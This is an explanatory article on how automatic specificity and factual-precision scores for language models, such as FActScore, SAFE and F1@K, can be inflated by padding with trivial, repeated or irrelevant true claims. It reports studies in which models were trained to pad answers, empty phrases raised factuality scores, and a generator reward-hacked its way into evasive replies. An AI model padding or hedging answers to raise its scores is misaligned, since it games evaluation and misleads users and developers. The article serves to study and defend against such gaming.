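# Gaming specificity measures with concrete but uninformative detail

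## Why answers are scored for specificity, and what padding does to the score

A specificity measure is an automatic score meant to be higher for concrete, detailed answers than for vague ones. Developers use these scores to compare and train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some measures count the names and numbers in an answer. Others count the statements that can be confirmed with a search engine, or use a second language model to grade how detailed the answer is. A model can raise its score on any of these measures by adding padding, which is detail that is concrete and often true but doesn't help the person who asked.

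### Why vague answers pass other tests

Evaluators began to penalize vagueness because vague answers did well on everything else. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers whether a chatbot's replies made sense in context. To test this measure, they built GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. The workers rated 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. The team therefore also asked whether each reply was specific to the conversation. The workers rated none of GenericBot's replies specific, against 39% of DialoGPT's, which put DialoGPT ahead on the average of the two scores, 51% to 35%.

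Tests of truthfulness have the same gap. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and it counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that always answered "No comment" would be perfectly truthful by this measure, and true but irrelevant answers also count as truthful. The test therefore also measures whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

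In both studies, people could tell a good answer from an empty one. For some questions, though, nobody can supply trusted labels, because the event lies in the future or because the model is better at the task than its examiners. For these cases, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for contradictions between a model's answers. In their negation test, the examiner asks for the probability that over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, asks separately for the probability that half or fewer will be, and checks whether the two sum to one. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, though the examiner may not be able to tell which. On 175 such pairs, the sums from OpenAI's GPT-4 were off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases, and those from the older GPT-3.5-turbo in 52.6%.

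Passing the test proves much less than failing it, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge, and a model can pass very easily. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies both the negation check and the paraphrase check, which requires the same answer to a reworded question. In their data, smaller violations also didn't reliably go with better forecasts. Models with larger negation violations tended to forecast worse on questions from forecasting websites (a correlation of 0.60), but better on questions generated from news articles (−0.36). The prose equivalent of the 50% forecast is a reply such as "that may depend on conditions", which a model can give to both a question and its negation without contradicting itself.

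The natural repair is to make noncommitment costly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did so with one extra term in a formula. Working without labels, they trained a small classifier on a language model's internal activations. For each yes-no question it outputs a probability p⁺ that "yes" is correct and a probability p⁻ that "no" is. Training minimizes a consistency loss:

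(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

This loss is zero whenever the two probabilities sum to one, so p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5 minimizes it but is useless. Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is 0.25 at that solution and zero when one of the probabilities is zero. The sum of the two losses favours confident answers, but a confident "yes" and a confident "no" have the same loss, whichever is correct.

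*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem using labels instead of probabilities. Given premises and a hypothesis, the model must output TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN. Negating the hypothesis swaps TRUE and FALSE but leaves UNKNOWN unchanged, so a model that outputs UNKNOWN both times is consistent. Under a strict prompt that left no room for written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 output UNKNOWN on 72.6% of the problems whose premises do settle the answer, and GPT-5.2 did so on 41.5%. Asking follow-up questions whenever a model output UNKNOWN both times cut those rates to 53.3% and 36.3%, and accuracy rose for both models. But on problems that really are undetermined, Claude's definite (and therefore wrong) answers rose from 13 to 21. Pressure against vague answers also applies when "it depends" is the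 right answer.

### Three families of specificity measure

A noncommittal answer is easy to spot when it is a 50% forecast or an UNKNOWN label, but a written answer can be noncommittal in many ways. Evaluators therefore try to measure how specific the written answer is instead.

The easiest way to measure specificity is to count surface features. A prompt in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has a language model count the names of people, places and organizations, together with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, and divide the total by the number of words. The model may not use outside knowledge, so an invented date counts as much as a real one.

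A second family of measures counts only claims that some body of evidence supports, so invented details don't raise the score. *SCORE* (2026), a framework for evaluating specialist, high-stakes answers, is a variant that checks whether each claim gives a hazard type, location, timeline and intensity that the retrieved documents confirm.

The remaining family of measures uses an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade an answer or choose between two. In *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (2026), four judges grade sentences from 1 to 5 using a rubric, a set of written criteria that gives higher marks for concrete details such as versions, file paths, commands and numbers. The rubric's example of a less specific sentence is "Restart the service", and the more specific version names the program, the exact command and the machine.

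These measures differ from informativeness, which is how much an answer reduces a reader's uncertainty about the question asked, and so depends on the question and the reader as well as the text. Specificity, as the counting prompt and the documentation rubric define it, depends only on the text, and neither set of instructions mentions a question. The crowd workers of 2020 came closer to judging informativeness, since they could see the conversation and had to decide whether the reply was specific to it. *SCORE* measures answer relevance separately from specificity, so an answer full of confirmed details about the wrong storm should do well on specificity and badly on relevance.

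Useful context is not always easy to tell from padding. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) sorts the text of model responses into the minimal answer, additional helpful information, explanation and irrelevant material. For a question about the capital of France, its example of additional helpful information is a remark that Paris is a center of art and culture, which many readers would call padding.

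### Precision, detail level and F1@K

Verified-claim measures have exact definitions, which makes it possible to work out what padding does to them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, use the name decompose-then-verify for the shared procedure. A language model splits the answer into claims, short statements that a program can check one at a time. A second step compares each claim with evidence, such as Wikipedia or search results, and marks it as supported or not. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, set out the usual quantities for an answer with T claims, of which the evidence supports S:

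- Factual precision is P = S/T, the share of claims that the evidence supports.
- The detail level is S itself.
- Recall is R = min(1, S/K), where K is a number that the evaluator picks in advance.
- F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R).

Precision alone would favour an answer that makes one safe claim and stops. The recall term is meant to prevent this. Recall normally means the share of the relevant facts that an answer covers, but this term uses a target number instead because, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, nobody can list every fact that a complete answer to an open question should contain. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets the target, K, to the median number of claims that a program extracts from the tested models' answers in the same domain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses recall in the ordinary sense. It builds a reference set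 of facts from documents retrieved for the query and measures how many of the relevant ones the answer covers.

With a bare target number, the subject of a claim drops out of the arithmetic. As long as S is no greater than K, the formula for F1@K simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

Each additional supported claim adds one to both S and T, which always raises the fraction because S is smaller than T + K. Once S passes K, recall stays at one. Further supported claims still raise the score if the answer contains an error, because the error becomes a smaller share of the claims and precision rises.

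### An invented example

Suppose someone asks, "Is the bridge safe to reopen?" Three answers come back.

- Answer A: "That may depend on conditions."
- Answer B: "No, two of its eight main cables have lost 30% of their steel."
- Answer C: "It opened in 1974, is 412 metres long, has eight main cables and carries four lanes; safety may depend on conditions."

Answer B contains two checkable claims: the bridge has eight main cables, and two of them have lost 30% of their steel. Answer C contains four, on the opening year, the length, the cables and the lanes. If the evidence supports every claim in both answers and the evaluator has set K to 4, the scores are as follows.

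| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the text | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Supported claims (detail level) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Factual precision | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Recall with K = 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1@4 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Settles the question | no | yes | no |

The measures do catch Answer A. But they also rank C above B, even though a reader who gave a safe reopening 50-50 odds would still do so after reading C. The negation test doesn't fix this, because B, the only answer of the three that commits to a position, is also the only one that can fail it. If the question becomes "Is the bridge unsafe to reopen?", a model must change B's "No" to "Yes" to pass, but it can repeat C word for word.

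Not every surface measure would rank C first. The ratio in *Same Text, Different Numbers* would rank B first because its seven categories exclude lengths and lane counts. B has one countable item in 13 words, and C has one in 21. But this result depends on which details C happens to include. If C gave a construction cost of $9 million instead of the length, it would have two countable items in 20 words and would score higher than B.

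An LLM judge could in principle notice that answer C dodges the question, provided its instructions mention dodging. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which judges compare two conversations, one of which has a single planted flaw, and must name the flaw. One of the seven flaw types is evasion, defined as hedging around the central claim and citing peripheral details without the figures the user needs. Answer C is a good example. Of the 21 judges tested, the strongest used the evasion label about as often as evasion was the planted flaw. The weakest overused it by 41.6 percentage points, applying it to flaws of other types. So a capable judge seems able to distinguish evasion from other flaws when the category is on its list, but a weak judge's verdict of "evasive" carries little information.

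### Four kinds of padding

Answer C uses only one way of padding an answer. There are four in all, and they call for different remedies.

- Trivial claims are true of nearly every subject of the same kind: the bridge is a structure, and it has two ends.
- Repeated claims restate a fact in new words: the bridge has eight main cables, and its main cables number eight.
- Irrelevant true claims, or filler claims, are real information about something the reader did not ask, such as the opening year.
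- Particulars that only look informative bear on the right subject and still leave the question open: engineers inspected the cables 14 times in six months and took 212 readings.

Jiang and colleagues identify trivial and repeated claims as two tricks that inflate factual precision scores, including those from the widely used metric FActScore. The filter that gives *CORE* its name removes both kinds of claim. Irrelevant claims must be checked against the prompt in some way. Amatya and colleagues note that FActScore and two of its successors, SAFE and VeriScore, credit any claim the evidence supports, even if it is irrelevant to what the user asked.

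The claim about the 212 readings is harder to filter out. It is true, appears only once, would be difficult to guess and concerns the bridge's safety, so it would pass filters for triviality, repetition and topic. But it leaves out the results of the readings, and an evaluator has to understand the question to notice that.

### From a score to a training target

A flawed score does limited damage when it only ranks finished answers, but it can do more when it is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and an update to the model's parameters makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to write whatever scores well, including text the score's designers didn't anticipate.

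Reward hacking occurs when the score goes up while the quality it stands for stays flat or gets worse. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which fixing one loophole led to another. The team wanted a generator model to write answers with false statements that a second model, the detector, would find hard to catch. The reward rose as the detector's success rate fell, but was zero if the detector never succeeded. The generator began to write accurate answers, which contain no false statement to catch. The team then restricted the reward to answers that omitted the known correct answer or named something absent from both the question and the source documents. The generator switched to trivial replies and refusals, which also omit the correct answer, so the team added a penalty of −1 for trivial or evasive text.

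That last step is the same fix evaluators made to the negation test, and it doesn't determine what kind of detail will replace the vague text. Someone has to measure the cables before a model can give Answer B, and its "No" could be wrong. The facts in Answer C would be in any encyclopedia entry on the bridge. When C scores at least as well as B, the score doesn't steer training toward B.

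## Scores that respond to the look of detail: rare words, names, numbers and LLM graders

### Steering a chatbot by word rarity

A specificity measure can distort text even when nobody trains a model on it. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) added such a measure, with an adjustable weight, to the step in which a chatbot chooses its next word. Their chatbot was a small neural network trained on Twitter exchanges and on conversations between crowd workers chatting in character. Without the measure, it produced dull replies such as "I like all kinds of music." Raising the weight showed how the same model wrote as specificity had more influence on its choice of words.

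The measure was word rarity. If a dataset contains R replies and a word appears in c of them, the word's raw rarity is log(R/c). The team rescaled this so that the commonest word has a rarity of 0 and the rarest a rarity of 1. At each step, every candidate word then received the score

log P(word) + w × rarity(word)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the word given the conversation so far, and w is the weight. With natural logarithms, a weight of 4 multiplies the odds of the rarest word against the commonest by about 55, and a weight of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. Only the first term depends on what the other person wrote, so a large enough weight drowns it out. These were some of the chatbot's replies to a person who mentioned studying law:

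| Weight | Rarity of the reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.6% | "Oh" |
| 0 | 17.1% | "That sounds like a lot of fun!" |
| 3 | 18.3% | The same remark, then "How long have you been studying?" |
| 7 | 38.5% | "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" |
| 10 | 71.9% | "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao", and more of the same |

At a weight of 3, the chatbot adds a relevant question, which is a real improvement. At 7, its words are more than twice as rare as at 0, but the reply makes no sense. The weight at which replies became nonsense varied between exchanges, so no single weight suits every conversation.

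More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each version of the chatbot and rated it. Among the rarity settings, they found a weight of 4 the most engaging. At that weight, the replies were about as specific as the human ones in the dataset. Workers rated this version more interesting and a better listener than one that only avoided repeating itself, but less fluent and less sensible. In a separate test, workers read two conversations and picked the more interesting chatbot. They preferred the weight of 4 to the plain version 75.5% of the time and the weight of 6 to the plain version 84.1% of the time. In both cases, their most common reason was that the chatbot gave more information. The two settings weren't compared directly, but ratings of interest seem to have kept rising after engagement peaked. A developer who collected only the interest ratings would have chosen too high a weight.

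See and colleagues also tried a gentler method. They sorted human replies into ten levels of rarity and trained the chatbot to write at whichever level they requested. The replies stayed sensible ("That sounds like a rewarding career!"), but their rarity changed much less, and the version they tested beat the plain one on interest only 56.2% of the time. This method limits both the gain and the damage because the model imitates replies that people wrote for a particular conversation. Reinforcement learning on a specificity score seems closer to the weighted method, because the score doesn't limit how far the text can drift from what a person would write.

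The team also tried to fix this by adding a second term for relevance, which favoured words close in meaning, as measured by word vectors, to the other person's last message. At a high setting, the chatbot answered a question about going out for coffee with "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." None of the four relevance settings did better with the crowd workers than having no relevance term. Measuring topic word by word can apparently produce padding too, in the form of lists of related words.

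### Counting names and numbers

Names, dates and sums of money are a better sign of detail than rare words, and a language model can count them without special training. *Same Text, Different Numbers* tested how reliably models do this. Seven inexpensive models from different companies read managers' answers to analysts' questions on 1,946 earnings calls that large American firms held in 2024. Each model counted the items in seven categories listed in the prompt and divided the total by the number of words. Researchers also asked the models for twelve other scores, including sentiment, integrity and a general rating of specificity.

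The models agreed least on the counting task, even though it has the most explicit rule of the thirteen. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.23, compared with 0.85 for sentiment and 0.52 over all thirteen measures. Differences between calls that were consistent across models accounted for only 4% of the variation in the ratio.

The models got both parts of the fraction wrong, the number of specific items and the number of words. The median count of specific items was 12 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 100 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A conventional program for recognizing names and numbers found about 1.3 per hundred words, or roughly 50 in a typical transcript. The word totals were worse. Two models gave about a tenth of the true length, and GPT-4o-mini gave more than twice the true length. DeepSeek's model wrote that it was estimating the total by dividing the number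 of characters by 4.5. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average correlation doubled to 0.47. They report that newer and stronger models disagree less, though a substantial gap remains.

The models' bad word counts matter for padding because dividing by length stops a longer answer from scoring higher merely by containing more items. A made-up length removes that protection, but an ordinary program can easily count the words instead. The count of specific items is harder to fix, because a date counts whether or not anyone wanted to know it. Disagreement between the models offers little protection against this. Their raw counts had an average rank correlation of 0.43, so they tended to agree on which transcripts contained more specific items, and most would probably rank a text higher if it were stuffed with dates.

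*Same Text, Different Numbers* deliberately leaves open which model, if any, is right. It compares the models with each other and with older word-counting measures. For the general specificity rating, the models' average had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the older measure. The paper scores statements that managers had already made, so it does not test what happens when a developer uses the ratio to choose among generated answers.

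Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, define specificity by depth rather than by counting. They have GPT-4o treat an argument as a tree, with the main thesis at the root and supporting points below it, and use the longest path as the score. This captures how far an argument develops its points, though a long chain of support for a side issue would presumably score as well as any other.

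### Trained predictors and written rubrics

A third option is to train a program on sentences that people have rated. *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* examines two such predictors. SpeciTeller, from 2015, was trained mainly on news text. The other, which Ko, Durrett and Li published in 2019, adapts to each new kind of text. The study had to use a later version of its code. Both predictors rely partly on sentence length and on the kind of word-rarity statistic that See and colleagues used.

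The researchers ran both predictors on Wikipedia and on the documentation for GitHub, the automation tool Ansible and the programming language Python. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 on Wikipedia sentences, 0.07 on GitHub's documentation and −0.07 on Ansible's, so they were almost unrelated on the last two. SpeciTeller rated Wikipedia as more specific than either set of documentation, while the other predictor rated it as less specific. They disagree partly because SpeciTeller's scores follow length closely in ordinary prose (a rank correlation of 0.75 on Wikipedia) but much less closely in technical writing, where a short command can be very exact.

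Three volunteers rated 80 of the technical sentences from 1 to 5 so that the scores could be compared with human judgment. Agreement between pairs of volunteers was only modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.30 on Ansible sentences and from 0.07 to 0.49 on GitHub ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. SpeciTeller's rank correlation with their pooled ratings was 0.48 for Ansible and 0.72 for GitHub. Qwen3-14B, a small language model applying the written rubric, reached 0.65 for Ansible and 0.61 for GitHub.

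Those correlations are respectable for a small sample, but the volunteers had the same rubric as the language model. The results therefore show that a model can follow the rubric roughly as people do, not that readers of the documentation wanted the file paths and version numbers it rewards.

The team then tested whether the predictors help to choose among generated texts. A language model wrote three revisions of each of 60 sentences, under instructions to add specificity, reduce it or leave it alone. A program picked the revision whose score changed as the instruction required, and a researcher who had not seen the scores judged whether its specificity had actually changed that way. The team compared this method with always taking the first revision.

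- With revisions by Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model, SpeciTeller's picks were right for 50 of the 60 sentences, against 43 for the first revision. The gain is 11.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 21.7.
- With revisions by the larger GPT-OSS-120B, they were right for 34, against 31. The interval runs from −6.7 to 16.7 points, so the gain may be chance.

The LLM graders with the rubric were not part of this selection. Even the Gemma result provides little evidence about padding, because a pick counted as right if the sentence had been made more specific on request. The researchers did not test factual accuracy or preservation of meaning, which they treat as separate questions.

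There is somewhat better evidence that selecting for specificity can help readers. According to the documentation study, Ko, Durrett and Li trained one chatbot on data without the most general replies and another on data without the shortest replies. Judges found the first more informative in 38.9% of comparisons and the second in 29.0%, and the rest were ties. This kind of filter only chooses among existing replies and doesn't reward a model for inserting details, which may be why it worked.

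### What judges prefer in whole answers

Most LLM judges have a broader task than grading specificity. They read two whole answers and pick the better one, so it would be useful to know how much detail sways them. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 language models choose the better answer in each pair. The same models also compared the two answers on 87 attributes, one at a time. The datasets' own labels for the better answer come from human raters, other AI models or a benchmark's marking scheme.

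The table gives three results for six of the attributes. The first column shows how often the dataset's label favours the answer with more of the attribute. The second is the attribute's weight in a statistical model that predicts the judges' own choices, where the average attribute has a weight of 1. The third shows how often two judges who preferred different answers still agreed on which answer had more of the attribute.

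| Attribute | Matches the dataset's label | Weight in judges' own choices | Agreement between opposed judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 78.8% | 3.94 | 66.0% |
| Relevance | 72.1% | 1.32 | 79.2% |
| Specificity | 64.1% | 0.59 | 89.7% |
| Detail level | 63.5% | 0.65 | 92.5% |
| Verbosity | 58.7% | 0.80 | 92.5% |
| Digression | 50.9% | 0.97 | 89.1% |

Specificity predicts which answer carries the "better" label, but less well than correctness or relevance. Its weight in predicting the judges' own choices is below average. The judges may still respond to detail, because the 87 attributes include several near-synonyms of specificity, such as detail level, depth and elaboration, and the statistical model divides the weight among them.

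The figure for digression is more worrying, because the answer that wanders further from the question has the "better" label about half the time. The labels therefore seem to carry almost no penalty for digression. One likely reason is that longer answers tend to contain both more digressions and more useful material, and a correlation can't separate the two. The results also vary widely by dataset. Choosing the wordier answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, which come from an AI model, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark-labelled set. Training a model on Nectar's labels would reward length, even if the developer didn't intend it.

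The last column suggests why graders of detail appeal to developers. Judges who disagree about the winner still agree nine times in ten on which answer is more specific, but only two times in three on which final answer is correct. (These figures exclude comparisons in which a judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped.) For one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 judges in the main analysis found the same plan more specific, yet eight preferred the other one. Specificity is easy to see, and a score for it will be more consistent than a score for correctness, but that consistency isn't evidence that the detail helps.

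Citations are a special case, since a citation looks like detail and also offers the reader a way to check a claim. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied how they affect choices between answers to scientific questions. Their main dataset contains 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and they had four LLM judges assess the same pairs. They distinguished the number of citations from their diversity, which is the entropy

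−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations of one paper have a diversity of 0, and one citation each of four papers has a diversity of 2.

The human researchers slightly preferred answers with more diverse citations and disliked answers with more citations. An advantage of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same advantage in number with a 3.5-point lower chance. For the LLM judges, the effect of diversity was about three to four times as large, between 5.2 and 7.5 points. The effect of number was −12.8 points for Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge, and −2.1 for Llama, with no clear effect for Gemma or Qwen. These estimates control for length and content. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, people again preferred more varied but fewer citations, and they also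 marked down answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

Neither people nor models simply reward more citations. The important difference is that the human raters could open the cited papers and the LLM judges couldn't. To a judge that sees only a name and a year, an invented or irrelevant reference may look as good as a sound one. But an answer that draws on many papers may well be better in ways that Hou and colleagues didn't measure, and the judges' preference would then be reasonable. It is also unclear whether a warning in the prompt would help. When the team added an instruction against favouring long answers, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

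### Adding text that contributes nothing

An experimenter can test whether a score responds to padding by adding padding to an otherwise unchanged answer. The documentation researchers did something close to this by editing 60 sentences by hand and scoring each one before and after. One sentence in the Ansible documentation introduces an example of how to display a computer's uptime. The editor added an invented figure, "02d 23h 58m 59s", and accidentally typed "such as" twice in front of it. SpeciTeller's score rose from 0.277 to 0.595. The figure does illustrate the format, but it is hard to believe that it made the sentence twice as informative. Removing a file path and a web address from another sentence cut its score from 0.960 to 0.127.

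Edits meant to add detail raised SpeciTeller's average score by 0.124 for GitHub sentences and 0.054 for Ansible ones, so the measure responds to detail as its designers intended. But these averages can't show whether SpeciTeller distinguishes useful details from useless ones, because the editors didn't compare the two. The scores are also noisy. Merely paraphrasing the Ansible sentences lowered their average score by 0.103, although the typical paraphrase barely changed the score.

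Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, ran a more direct test, on programs that score how well a summary agrees with its source document. These programs aren't specificity measures, but they do the same job as the checking step in a verified-claim score. The test covered six of them:

- SummaC-Conv estimates entailment, the relation in which one statement's truth guarantees another's.
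- UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to score a text against a source.
- QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers that the two texts give.
- ChatGPT-DA is a prompt that asks a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, for a grade.

To find wording that might inflate the scores, Ramprasad and Wallace took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each program and looked for unusually common word pairs. This led them to the fragment "the document discusses", which contains no facts. They also wrote an equally uninformative sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document.

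When they submitted one of these phrases in place of a summary, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored it, on average, more than 0.2 points higher than the real summary it replaced. Adding a phrase to the end of a real summary raised the scores by 0.1 to 0.15. Correcting a factual error by hand raised them by about as much, except on SummaC-Conv, where it didn't raise them at all. ChatGPT-DA's grades hardly changed. Ramprasad and Wallace also give some extreme examples, which they picked for effect. A sentence about the release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 on AlignScore, and a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 on MiniCheck.

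The effect of empty phrases shows that a trained program can respond to wording alone. In a second experiment, closer to padding in the usual sense, Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that contained an error and, without correcting it, added sentences copied at random from the source. The additions were true and had nothing to do with the error. Scores rose disproportionately for every program except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA, and in many cases they rose at least as much as when the error was fixed. There is some logic to this, because a larger share of the text now agrees with the source, just as an extra supported claim raises factual precision. But the summary would mislead a reader who relied on it as much as before. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend giving more weight to a summary's core content, which would require a program to identify that content.

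The language model did best in both experiments, but it sometimes graded from memory when the researchers gave it source documents altered to contradict well-known facts. In 3.1% of these cases, it ranked a true summary that the document didn't support above a false one that the document did support. The rate of such reversals was 0.2% for unaltered documents. The model's resistance to padding may also depend on what its prompt asks. If the prompt asks about agreement with a source, adding a random true sentence that leaves the error in place shouldn't raise the score. But it could if the rubric gives marks for versions, file paths and numbers, because the added sentence may well contain more of them.

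## Trivial and repeated claims that raise factual precision

Measures that check each claim against evidence should resist empty phrases, but a claim can match the evidence and still be useless to the reader. Jiang and colleagues exploited this weakness in FActScore, which checks claims about a person against Wikipedia, and SAFE, which checks claims against search results.

### Counting one sentence at a time

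These programs usually give the language model one sentence at a time to split into claims. No step compares claims from different sentences. If an answer says ten times that Joe Biden is a human, the program counts ten supported claims, and factual precision is 100%.

Splitting can also multiply the claims within a sentence. Jiang and colleagues give the example of two sentences that describe the French footballer Adil Rami as a professional player, a center-forward and part of a squad. The splitter turns them into nine claims. Eight are true variations on the fact that he plays football professionally. The ninth, that he is a center-forward, is false, because he is a defender. Factual precision is therefore 8/9, or 89%, even though the only claim a reader couldn't have guessed is wrong.

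Anyone with access to a chatbot can produce trivial, repeated claims that score high on factual precision. When asked for an ordinary biography of Rami, a chatbot gave an answer that scored 81.5%. It was then asked for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about him, repeated in several paraphrases. The reply called him a professional player, part of a squad and a player in a league, and it scored 100%. This single example was chosen to make the point, so it doesn't show how reliably the prompt works.

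### Training models to pad

For a larger test, Jiang and colleagues trained models to pad their answers to an ordinary request. They collected the names of 1,024 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly across levels of fame and groups of regions, and set aside 112 for testing. They also wrote two paragraphs by hand about each of five people from the original FActScore dataset.

In one paragraph of each pair, Jiang and colleagues made uninformative claims, such as "Song Kang won't live forever" and "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight." The other paragraph restated a single fact about twenty times. For example, Emmett Skilton "first saw the light of day in New Zealand", and his "birth certificate says New Zealand". Using these paragraphs as examples, Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote five more of each kind for every name.

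The team then tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, on the results. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. The training prompt was FActScore's usual request for a biography, so the tuned models padded their answers whenever someone asked for one. The table compares the factual precision of these answers with that of Mistral-7B's normal answers.

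| Topic and metric | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 35.4% |
| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 53.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 40.5% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 70.3% | 36.0% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
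| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 49.5% | 39.5% |

Uninformative padding raised Mistral's FActScore on biographies by 29 points, and repetitive padding raised it by 24. The gains were much smaller where the normal answers were already accurate, and uninformative text added almost nothing on medical questions. With uninformative text, even GPT-2 scored higher than Mistral did with its normal biographies, because a model needs only a person's name to write that the person exists.

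Repetition worked badly for GPT-2 on biographies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must have at least some information about a person before it can repeat it. This fits the arithmetic: if every sentence restates one fact, the sentences are all true or all false, so the average score is roughly the share of people for whom the model generated a true fact. But in geography, GPT-2 scored 80.7% with repetition, higher than with uninformative text. One explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that place names may reveal more, since a model can repeat that a lake is a lake without any other information about it.

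The two kinds of padding also overlap. Mistral received the same instruction for both, which allowed repetition, and only the examples differed. The uninformative paragraph about Rami, for instance, mentions twice that he exists.

These percentages come from an earlier generation of models. Mistral-7B also split and checked the claims, and a current model would make fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes probably wouldn't stop the attack, because most of the padding is true. A better checker might raise the scores of padded text, since it could accept "has weight" for a person whose Wikipedia article never mentions it.

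### Covering errors with padding

A paragraph that consists entirely of trivialities is easy to spot. A few trivial sentences at the end of a real biography are less obvious, and they can hide errors from the metric. Suppose an answer has n claims with precision p, and someone appends m claims with precision q. The new precision is

(np + mq)/(n + m)

This is higher than p whenever q is higher than p, so padding raises factual precision whenever it is more accurate than the original answer.

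Jiang and colleagues tested this by damaging Mistral's normal biographies. They extracted the claims that Wikipedia supported, had GPT-3.5 falsify each one with a probability of one half, and had GPT-4o merge the results into readable text. FActScore fell only from 54.0% to 47.7%, even though the damaged biographies should contain about half as many true claims as the clean ones. As the researchers describe the procedure, they built the new text only from supported claims, so the original errors disappeared while new ones replaced about half of the true claims.

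The team then appended sentences from the tuned models:

| Sentences appended | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 47.7% | 50.4% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 55.8% | 57.0% |
| Repetitive | 47.7% | 50.3% | 52.0% | 53.8% | 55.3% | 56.2% |

Six uninformative sentences or eight repetitive ones were enough to raise the precision of the damaged biographies above that of the clean ones. By the formula, a damaged biography needs about 22 claims of uninformative padding for every 100 it already contains to overtake a clean one, if the padding has a precision of 83.0%, as it did on its own.

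### Why F1@K misses the problem

The recall term in F1@K and penalties for short answers don't lower the score of padded text, because padding adds supported claims. The hand-written paragraph about Rami's football has 20 sentences. If each sentence yields one supported claim, the paragraph's F1@20 is a perfect 1. A real biography with 15 claims, 12 of them supported, scores 2 × 12/(15 + 20), or 0.69.

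Wei and colleagues, who introduced SAFE and F1@K in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), state that F1@K assumes an answer contains no repeated facts. According to *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), Wei and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that language models don't repeat facts. Even if that were true of today's models, a model trained to raise its F1@K might learn to repeat them. An answer that repeats nothing can also raise its score by listing twenty different trivial facts.

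Wan and colleagues also dispute the factual premise. Long answers often have an overview, a body and a summary that repeat the same points. One answer about the theory of knowledge states in one sentence that a priori knowledge is justified by reason and logic, and in a later one that it is based on pure reason and logic. SAFE extracted four claims from those two sentences. Wan and colleagues found fault with 39 of the 57 claims SAFE extracted from the whole answer, though some of the 39 were vague or subjective rather than redundant.

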